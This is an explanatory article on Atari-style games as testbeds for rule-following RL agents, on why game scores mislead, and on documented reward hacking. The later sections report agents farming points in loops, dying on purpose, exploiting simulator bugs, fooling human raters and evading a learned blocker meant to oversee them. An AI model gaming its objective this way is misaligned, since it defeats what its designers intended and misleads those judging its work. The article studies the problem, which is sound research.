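# Atari-Style Games as a Testbed for Ethical Learning, and the Limits of Game Scores as a Measure of Good Behaviour

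## What are Atari-style environments, and why study good behaviour in them?

Atari-style environments are simple video games that a learning program plays in place of a person. The best-known collection is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Its makers built it to test general-purpose AI methods, especially reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most-used benchmark in RL.

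A smaller group of researchers uses the same games, or close copies, to study good behaviour. Training pushes the agent, the program that chooses the actions, towards scoring points. These researchers add a rule that has no effect on the score, or one that the agent must give up points to follow, and check whether the agent follows it. Pac-Man is the usual example because eating ghosts earns points and the added rule can forbid it. Neufeld et al. (2026) still test new methods on the game.

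An obvious limit of this approach is that the harm isn't real. The ghosts in Pac-Man are data and can't suffer, so eating one is wrong only because a researcher has stipulated that it is.

### What the agent meets

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE), by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), gives the Atari 2600's working memory as 128 bytes, less than one text message can hold. The console draws 60 screens, or frames, a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, including doing nothing. Many games need fewer. The *Pacman* page in the Farama Foundation's current ALE documentation lists five by default: the four directions and no action.

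At each step the agent receives a frame and returns an action. The ALE passes the action as joystick input to an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and the emulator computes the next frame. Beyond this, the ALE does little more than read the screen and two fixed addresses in the console's memory, which hold the score and the number of lives left (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*). The change in score from one frame to the next normally serves as the reward.

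Even teaching an agent to avoid dying is a design choice, and researchers disagree about whether to use the life count for it. If a lost life takes no points away, an agent can learn that dying is bad only from the points it fails to earn afterwards. Some researchers therefore end each training game at the first lost life. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) advise against this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information and partly because they doubt that it helps.

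The original games also contain no randomness, so the same start and the same inputs always give the same result. An agent could therefore reach a high score by memorising one long series of button presses and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator some chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The default is 25%, which according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. Anyone counting broken rules has to account for this, because a repeated action can carry Pac-Man into a ghost after the agent has chosen to turn away.

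### How an agent learns from points

In RL, the *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next. In Pac-Man, it includes where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which dots remain, and how long the ghosts will stay edible. An *action* is one of the joystick inputs. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the *reward* is the number that the learning algorithm receives after each action. A single frame does not contain the full state because a still picture does not show which way anything is moving, so in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent the last four frames together.

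Training aims at the *return*, which is the total reward from the present step to the end of the game, usually with later rewards counting for less. Mnih and colleagues write the return from step *t* as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the step at which the game ends, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a 200-point ghost ten steps away adds only about 70 points to the return. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally play better when they train on discounted rewards, although researchers judge them on the undiscounted total.

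One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, written *Q(s, a)*, of the return the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of Pac-Man in which a single step of Q-learning is easy to follow. The agent gains 10 points for eating a dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 500 for colliding with an ordinary ghost, which also ends the game, and 1 for every step, which discourages delay. Power pellets in the corners of the maze make the ghosts edible for 40 frames, and the agent gains 200 points for each ghost it eats in that time.

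Suppose an edible ghost is one square to the left, and the agent's estimate for moving left is 50. (The estimates are invented, as are the discount factor of 0.9 and the learning rate of 0.1.) The agent moves left and eats the ghost, for a reward of 200 − 1 = 199. It then looks up its estimate for the best action in the new state, say 100, and works out what the old estimate ought to have been:

199 + 0.9 × 100 = 289

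The old estimate for moving left was too low by 239. A learning rate of 0.1 corrects a tenth of the error, so the estimate rises from 50 to 73.9. During training, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, in case it has missed something better. After many such corrections, it heads for edible ghosts whenever they are within reach. A researcher's belief that eating ghosts is wrong would not change any number in this calculation unless the researcher acted on it.

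A table with one entry for every state and action would be impossibly large for a real Atari game. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce the estimates from the pixels. Each correction adjusts the network's weights, so what the agent learns in one situation can also apply to similar ones. Their system, the deep Q-network or DQN, played seven games with the same design and settings. It beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The agent received only the screen, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions.

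### Score, reward, intended goal and norm

Using the score as the reward is a convenient convention. The score already exists, the software can read it from memory, and the same procedure works across dozens of games without anyone defining success for each one. But this convention also makes it easy to confuse four things that different people decide.

| Term | Who decides it | In Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
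| Score | The game's designers | 10 for a dot, 200 for a ghost, and so on |
| Reward | The researcher who trains the agent | The change in score, or some altered version of it |
| Intended goal | Whoever wants the agent to play | Clear the maze without getting caught |
| Norm | Whoever adds a rule | Do not eat ghosts |

Even in routine work, the reward used to train an agent can differ from the game's score. Because point scales vary widely between games, Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, the four ghosts that a player can eat after one power pellet are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn, according to *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (2011). After clipping, each ghost is worth 1, the same as a dot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes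 clipping as often acceptable, but "not the same as optimizing the original game score".

The intended goal can differ from both. A person who sets an agent to play Pac-Man usually wants it to clear the maze, yet in the version that Noothigattu and colleagues used, eating three ghosts is worth more than clearing the maze. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained an agent built on a language model to play a Pac-Man game with slightly different rules, in which a power pellet is worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, although the player can finish without eating any power pellets. They measured score, learning reward and completion separately, and warn that a high total does not show that an agent can reliably finish a level. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, trace many surprising behaviours in RL to this gap between what designers implicitly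 want and the reward they specify.

A norm usually concerns how the agent plays more than what it should achieve. Noothigattu and colleagues chose "not eating ghosts" as their norm. Their maze has 97 dots, worth 970 points in total, and winning adds 500. Finishing takes more than 100 steps, which removes at least 100 points, so an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. Eating ghosts can add 800, which raises the maximum to 2,170. Keeping the norm therefore lowers the maximum score by more than a third. The final score does not show whether the agent kept the norm, since a total of 1,300 could come from a nearly perfect game with no ghosts eaten or from a mediocre one with several.

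Researchers set such norms quite freely. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, while the "vegetarian" Pac-Man of *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) has to spare only the blue one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses a vegan variant with an exception for self-defence, which applies when Pac-Man is next to the orange ghost. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the agent has a duty of benevolence, which covers the ghost only because the researchers assert that eating a blue ghost "counts as eating a person". The benevolent agent behaves just as the vegan one does, although the logic behind the prohibition is different.

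Giacobbe and Kroening describe as "highly subjective" their choice of 43 safety properties for Atari games, which include not losing lives and not overheating a gun. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) is sceptical of the Pac-Man work, where "presumably" the idea is that Pac-Man acts ethically insofar as he eats no ghosts. There is disagreement over whether following this kind of rule should be called "ethical".

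### Why researchers use games anyway

The reasons for studying good behaviour in these games are mostly practical. An agent learning by trial and error makes a very large number of mistakes, and in a game they hurt nobody. The games also run quickly. Bellemare and colleagues could run the emulator at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. Delfosse and colleagues later rewrote more than 45 of the games to run on graphics processors, and their agents complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on a single processor. At that speed, a researcher can let an agent break a rule many thousands of times, then change one detail of the training and start again.

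The ALE can also save the complete state of the console and restore it later, so a researcher can put two agents in front of the same ghost at the same distance and compare what they do. Researchers can't recreate a real encounter with a pedestrian this exactly for two different drivers.

The mechanics are also known, in the sense that the same inputs reliably produce the same results once sticky actions are off. But the original game code is closed and hard to interpret, so a researcher who wants to know whether Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost may have to infer it from the screen or the memory. The rewrite was partly meant to solve this problem. In the new versions, a researcher can read the position of every object and change the game with a few lines of code. Delfosse and colleagues suggest, for example, adding a penalty for violent actions such as punching.

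Bellemare and colleagues also valued the games because outsiders made them. A researcher who designs a test may unintentionally design one that suits the method under test, and commercial games from decades ago are free of this "experimenter's bias". This advantage only partly carries over to the study of good behaviour. The console's library is full of shooters and beat-'em-ups, so the games often award points for acts that somebody might plausibly forbid, and researchers don't have to invent the temptation. But researchers still choose which act to forbid and what counts as a breach, and those choices can reintroduce bias.

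Atari games offer a narrow range of situations, and research on rule-keeping also uses simpler or richer environments. A gridworld is a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time, and it is often simple enough for a researcher to list every state. A text adventure describes each scene in words, and the player types a command or chooses from a list. It can include characters, promises and thefts that would be hard to show on an Atari screen. Craftax is a fast survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It combines features of the dungeon game NetHack with Crafter, which *Octax* (2025) describes as a simplified, Minecraft-like environment centred on managing resources.

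## What does a game score measure, and what does it leave out?

Programmers designed arcade scores for people who already knew what the game was about. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The player gains points for punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching the joey. Someone who has read the instructions already knows that the joey matters, so they can treat the points as encouragement and a way to compare attempts.

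An RL agent trained on game score learns only from the points it earns. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) observe that punching monkeys in *Kangaroo* earns more in total than climbing does, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. One kind of agent they trained averaged 2,777 points without completing the level, close to the 3,035 of their human reference player. When they added a reward for getting nearer to the joey, the agent completed the level.

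A game score is a running total of points for the events a programmer chose to count. The total does not show how a player won the points, such as whether a Pac-Man player got them by eating ghosts. Damage does not affect the score if the programmer attached no points to it. A player can also collect points without understanding the task.

Some scores do not track progress through the game. *TextQuests* (2025) tests language models on Infocom's text adventures, whose built-in scores rewarded human players for exploration and cleverness. Because a player can finish some of these games without the maximum score, the benchmark adds a separate measure that counts checkpoints on the way to the end. Human scores are also an uncertain standard for comparison because, as Bellemare and colleagues warn, people often play without trying to maximise the score.

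### Putting different games on one scale

Raw scores from different games are not comparable. A total of 90 is close to perfect in Boxing and negligible in Seaquest, a submarine game. Researchers therefore usually convert each result into a *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here *random* is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and *human* is the score of a reference player. An agent that scores the same as random play gets 0%, and one that matches the reference player gets 100%. For Pong, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues list −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for a human and 16.4 for their standard neural-network agent. The agent therefore gets (16.4 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 37.1 / 35.3, or 105%.

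The same calculation for all nine of their games gives these results:

| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 2,148% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 148% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 114% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 105% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 57% |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 25% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 23% |
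| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 837 | 4% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −46% |

The agent falls short of the human in five games out of nine, and in Skiing it does worse than random button-pressing, yet its mean score is 286%, almost three times the human level. The high mean comes almost entirely from Boxing, because the reference player scored only 4.3 there. In one of their charts, the researchers replace that figure with 100 to keep the bars readable. The same substitution in the table lowers the mean to 58%, with no change in the agent's play.

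Bellemare and colleagues ran into this problem when they introduced the ALE. One of their learning methods looked far better than the others on average, entirely because of the shooter Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the best of their simple baseline programs scored 2. They suggested using the median, which is less sensitive to extreme scores. The median of the table is 57%, which is more sensible, but it would stay at 57% however badly the agent did at Skiing. They also proposed plotting the share of games in which an agent reaches each level, which at least shows the failures.

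A high normalised score can also come from not playing. In the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, the best policy in Tennis was to do nothing, since an agent that never serves can't lose a point. That agent scores 0, which is 154% of human performance using the reference values in the table, slightly more than the trained agent's score.

### Reward clipping

Researchers normalise scores after training to compare results, but they clip score changes during training, which affects what the agent learns. Clipping turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. This keeps corrections to the network at a similar size in every game, so the same settings can work for all of them, but it also removes differences in size among gains and among losses.

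In Skiing, for example, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe it, the agent loses between 3 and 7 points at each step and receives a large reward at the end in proportion to the number of flag pairs it has skied between. After clipping, it loses 1 point at each step and gains 1 at the end, whether it passed one pair of flags or ten. The agent still has an incentive to finish quickly, but almost none to steer between the flags. The game is difficult even without clipping. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents scored about −23,000 with or without it, and they attribute the failure to the long delay between passing a flag and receiving the reward.

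Clipping discards the size of rewards, which matters when a researcher tries to discourage an act by subtracting points. Suppose Pac-Man loses 500 points whenever he does something forbidden and gains 10 for each dot. Without clipping, the agent would need 50 dots to make up for one breach, but with clipping it needs only one, and a second dot puts it ahead. A researcher who adds a penalty to a standard training program without switching off clipping could easily make this mistake.

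### What a good Pong score hid

Unlike the Kangaroo agent, which visibly departs from what people wanted, the Pong agent does exactly what they wanted, but it chooses its moves in a surprising way. Each side moves a paddle up and down and gains a point when the other misses the ball. The first to reach 21 wins, so the agent's final score, its points minus its opponent's, lies between −21 and 21. An agent with a high score must be returning the ball, but it may not be following the ball's movement, even though that is the natural assumption.

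Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen with their positions, then computes relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree picks the action by comparing these numbers with thresholds. When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

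This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

They then tested trained agents, without further training, in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural-network agents fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, a common inspection method that highlights the parts of the image that most affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. They had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that understood the game.

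Deleting the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and training again fixed the problem, and the new agent coped with the invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong, it averaged 17.5 points, while the agent that had relied on the opponent's paddle averaged 17.2. Results varied by almost 2 points between runs, so the score alone was not enough to distinguish the two agents.

The agents may have failed because they had never seen a screen with a paddle missing. A second variation largely rules out this explanation by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained on ordinary images scored a perfect 21 in normal Pong and −4.4 against this "lazy" opponent. Agents that received the objects' properties as a list of numbers lost every point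 against it, but agents whose images showed only the objects, with the background blacked out, still scored 20. The researchers conclude that fixing this failure does not require a symbolic list of objects, contrary to what the SCoBots paper had argued. They also found that masking the background did not consistently protect agents when the mechanics of other games were changed.

Further work suggests that the same problem occurs in other Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed many of the games in ways that mostly made them easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents' scores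 fell in most of them, and even IMPALA, the algorithm that adapted best among those trained directly on images, lost more than half its performance in 10. Delfosse and colleagues, who built the rewritten games of JAXtari, reported the same pattern in October 2026, with losses even when they only swapped the pictures of objects. They reasonably caution that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, and that a drop in those cases is weaker evidence about what the agent had learned.

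Some agents learn a model of the game, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined the models of five such agents directly and found them clearly weaker than the agents' play would suggest. The gap was widespread across a benchmark of 26 games.

The Pong agent's victories were real. It broke no rule, and within the original game the opponent's paddle is an excellent clue. But the experiments give reason to doubt that a good score shows what an agent has learned. The same doubt applies when an agent appears to keep a rule, because an agent that never touches a ghost in training may be responding to something that happened to coincide with ghosts.

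### Suits on goals and rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) helps explain why a score can leave out so much. Suits divides game-playing into four elements. The first is a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The second is the permitted means of reaching that goal, and the third is rules that forbid more efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The fourth is an attitude Suits calls "lusory", from the Latin for game, in which players accept the rules just because doing so makes the game possible. He summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

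A player can reach a game's goal without winning. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first but hasn't won the race. A boxer who shoots his opponent can keep him down for a count of ten, but he hasn't won the match either.

In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from his book *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break any rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan rearranges the pieces to put Abdul's king in checkmate and announces that he has won. Abdul throws all the other pieces on the floor and points out that his king is free to move. By then, nobody can tell from the board who is winning, because that is possible only when both men follow the rules.

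Like the position of the pieces in a board game, a score is good evidence of success when the players share an understanding of what counts as playing. People bring that understanding to the game, but an RL agent has only the score and whatever limits the software enforces.

The norms that researchers add to Pac-Man fit Suits's description of a rule well. "Do not eat ghosts" forbids an efficient way to get points, and a person could enjoy the challenge of playing under that restriction. The norm in effect creates a new game, but eating ghosts still adds to the score.

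Suits also mentions rules that carry a fixed penalty. A hockey player, for example, may rightly decide that a foul is worth the penalty. A norm works the same way for an RL agent if a researcher expresses it only as a deduction from the reward, because training favours the forbidden act whenever it earns more than the deduction. Suits's other rules are different, because a player who breaks them is no longer playing the game.

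### Nguyen on value capture, and Goodhart's law

Suits explains the assumptions behind a score, while C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, examines how living with scores affects people. He describes a couple on a European holiday who turned down the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always present, and they had no comparable measure of art or friendship.

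Nguyen uses *value capture* to mean a process with three conditions. An agent, which can be a person or a group, has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The agent's surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number. That version then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning without being adapted to the agent's own circumstances. He contrasts this with the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether it has helped, and change or drop the target if it hasn't.

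An RL agent does not meet the first condition because it has no richer aim in Kangaroo for the points to displace, so it is not "captured". The researchers who train it do meet the condition, since they may want general intelligence or safe behaviour and still compare methods by their average normalised score. Nguyen calls a similar pattern *application capture*, in which an academic still describes their aim as truth and understanding but judges each article by its citations. Changing a game to see whether the agent still scores well is closer to the controlled use that he recommends, because it checks whether the score indicates what the researchers wanted it to.

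*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Unlike value capture, it concerns the measure, and it can apply even when nobody's values have changed. When people play Kangaroo to rescue the joey, points may be a fair sign of progress, because players pick them up on the way. But training favours points however the agent gets them, so the link between points and progress can break. Dharna and colleagues collect many cases of this general kind, including an agent that sought out hallucinations inside a game to fake success.

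The law describes a tendency, and how far it applies depends on how much the measure differs from the goal. In Pong, outscoring the opponent is the same as winning, so training an agent harder on the score still trains it to win, even if it watches the wrong object.

### The case for scores

Scores became the standard measure because they are objective and convenient. Two laboratories don't have to agree about whether an agent played well, and nobody has to watch thousands of games. A fixed measure also lets researchers track progress. In the first ALE experiments, learning agents beat simple baseline programs in 40 of 55 games, but in some games they scored far below a person. By 2020, according to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, agents had reached superhuman scores in all the Atari games.

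A score also doesn't depend on whether a strategy looks right to an expert, which can be an advantage. Dharna and colleagues describe AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the program's human operator had made an error, but it helped AlphaGo win, and Go players have since studied the idea. If a judge had rewarded conventional play during training, AlphaGo might have learned to avoid such moves. However, the reward in Go is for winning, which is also what the designers wanted, while Atari scores don't always match what designers want.

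Comparisons between scores are fair only when the conditions match. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained the same algorithm for the same number of frames under two common Atari set-ups, which differed in whether they used sticky actions, in reward clipping and in how many frames the agent skipped between decisions. In Kangaroo, the agent averaged 790 points (25% of human performance) in the set-up with sticky actions and 13,297 points (444%) in the one without.

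Scores were also essential to uncovering the problem in Pong. The decision tree led the researchers to suspect it, and they confirmed it when they hid the opponent and the agent's score collapsed.

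## How do agents score well without playing as intended?

The Kangaroo agent that punched monkeys instead of rescuing the joey was *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. Researchers also call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Neither term implies that the agent means to cheat.

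Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, and the agent collects points within the game's rules for something nobody wanted. In the second, a bug or missing limit in the game world lets the agent earn a sensible reward without doing the task. The distinction mainly helps developers choose a repair, since they can fix a flawed score by changing what earns points but must change the software to fix a flawed world. Many cases fit both descriptions. For example, points for hitting a target may be harmless unless the target reappears after every hit.

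### Flawed scores

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, although most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing ability and used it as the reward.

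The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It also scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. OpenAI reported no fix. It suggested having the agent imitate people, asking people to rate its play, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer what such games are usually about. (Agents have since found ways to fool human raters too.)

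Later accounts have changed some details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the ALE, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents, and its post never mentions Atari. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a "shaping reward", meaning extra reward for steps toward a goal. In OpenAI's account, the points are the game's score. The researchers' mistake was to trust a score that someone else had designed for human players.

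Reward shaping led to unintended play in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies fight in real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) turns the game into a set of small battles where a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for victory. Protoss enemies have shields that slowly recover after damage. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the challenge's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units and instead let the shields recover, then shot at them again for more reward.

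Dharna and colleagues say that the developers patched this exploit, but not how. Even so, *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same behaviour two years later, in a battle between three long-range units and five close-range ones. After a little training, the agents won almost every time. Then their total reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, apparently because they had learned to keep enemies alive. The challenge also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which would remove the incentive to keep enemies alive. But the 2021 paper calls learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard in most tasks". Shaping also leaves the best strategy unchanged if the extra points take a "potential-based" form.

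A reward for curiosity can fail in a similar way. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which tens of thousands of actions may pass before anything important happens. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing combinations that counted as new. Whidden raised the novelty threshold so that these small changes earned nothing, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

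People exploit scores too. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to build a program that could win NetHack by fetching an amulet from deep in a dungeon and escaping with it. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Every program had to play a rotating set of characters, and the easiest way for a team to raise its median was to keep the weak ones, such as the Tourist and the Healer, alive a little longer.

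Several entries therefore stayed near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protected weak characters but brought them no closer to the amulet. It probably also contributed to many characters starving, because those who don't explore run out of food. Some programs also ended a game once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. Dharna and colleagues describe staying in the early levels as something the agents learned, but Hambro and colleagues call it intentional. The three best entries were hand-written programs with no neural network, so their programmers were responsible for at least some of the hacking.

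The winning program's median score was 5,300. A player needs at least 12,200 points to win NetHack, and winning human games average 6.98 million. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to ability over a wide range, although some experts try to win with as few points as possible. It was much less useful for comparing programs that were far from winning. The organisers suggested that future contests could give credit for particular achievements on the way to the amulet, but they had not tested this.

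In Road Runner, an Atari game based on the cartoon, agents have learned to die on purpose. The player eats birdseed for points while running from the Coyote. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to score well without losing a life on Level 1. But an agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of Level 1, where it scores more points than it can on the harder Level 2.

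Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking fatal moves. A person watched the first 4.5 hours of training and intervened whenever the Coyote was about to catch the agent, and a neural network trained on those decisions then took over. An early version of the network stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The network presumably missed the danger because that position looked unlike the others. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training examples and trained it again. Deaths continued, but fell to about one in every 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 for an agent with no oversight.

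### Why a loop can beat finishing

An agent may go round in circles because circling earns more points than finishing, or because training gives too little weight to a distant reward. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a race lasts up to 1,000 steps. Finishing takes 500 steps, earns 1,000 points and ends the game. The agent can instead drive in a loop that earns 10 points every 20 steps until time runs out. The discount factor is 0.99, the value Saunders and colleagues used for Road Runner.

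From the start of the race, the discounted value of finishing is

$$1000 \times 0.99^{500} \approx 6.6$$

and the discounted value of looping is

$$10 \times (0.99^{20} + 0.99^{40} + \dots + 0.99^{1000}) \approx 45$$

Looping for the whole race earns 500 points and finishing earns 1,000, so the score ranks the two strategies correctly. Discounting reverses that order, and training therefore favours the loop by almost seven to one. The reward for finishing comes so late that discounting removes more than 99% of its value, while the points from the first few laps keep most of theirs.

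If the reward for each lap is raised to 30 points, looping earns 1,500 points over the race, which makes it the higher-scoring strategy. The table compares the two versions and adds a discount factor of 0.999, which makes the agent give much more weight to later rewards.

| | Finish | Loop at 10 points | Loop at 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Discounted value at 0.99 | 6.6 | 45 | 135 |
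| Discounted value at 0.999 | 606 | 313 | 939 |

With the setting that gives more weight to later rewards, finishing is worth about twice as much as the 10-point loop, so changing one number in the training program solves that problem. Fixing the 30-point loop still requires changing the points or the track.

CoastRunners resembles the 30-point version. Circling the lagoon scored more than completing the course normally, so even a more patient agent would have had a reason to do it. The behaviour in Road Runner may have a different cause. Saunders and colleagues call dying on Level 1 a *local optimum*, a strategy that beats all similar strategies but is not the best available. An agent that could play Level 2 well would score more by going on, as a human player would soon discover. But the agent must first play Level 2 badly for a long time, and during that time it scores more by dying on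 Level 1.

### Flawed game worlds

Some exploits depend on the software behaving in ways its makers did not expect. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found one in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of each. They used an *evolution strategy* rather than RL to maximise the game's score. This method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each one play, combines the alterations from the 50 highest scorers to produce the next network, and then repeats the process.

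One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. Instead of advancing to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and awarded the network close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers did not know why and reported no fix. The same network did not trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moments. Its average score of 263,242 was far from its typical score either with or without the bug.

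Another Q\*bert network worked within the rules. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to regain the lost life. The network repeated this cycle and stopped trying to finish the level. This exploit is closer to a scoring flaw, since the game worked as programmed but awarded too many points for one event.

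In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hide-and-seek agents exploited a simulated physical world. Two teams played in an area with walls, ramps and movable boxes, which agents could grab or lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The researchers wanted competition to produce inventive but physically sensible play, and gave no reward for using the objects.

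According to Dharna and colleagues, the play area in early versions had no edge, and the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the area and deducting 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside it. The hiders later found that they could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so that the seekers could not use it.

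The seekers' best-known exploit was "box surfing". The hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock the ramps at the edge of the area so that nobody could use them to climb in. The seekers responded by moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, and if the agent was gripping the box underneath it, the box moved too.

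In this case the hiders partly countered the exploit by learning to lock every box before building, though the underlying flaw remained in the simulator. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the defence.

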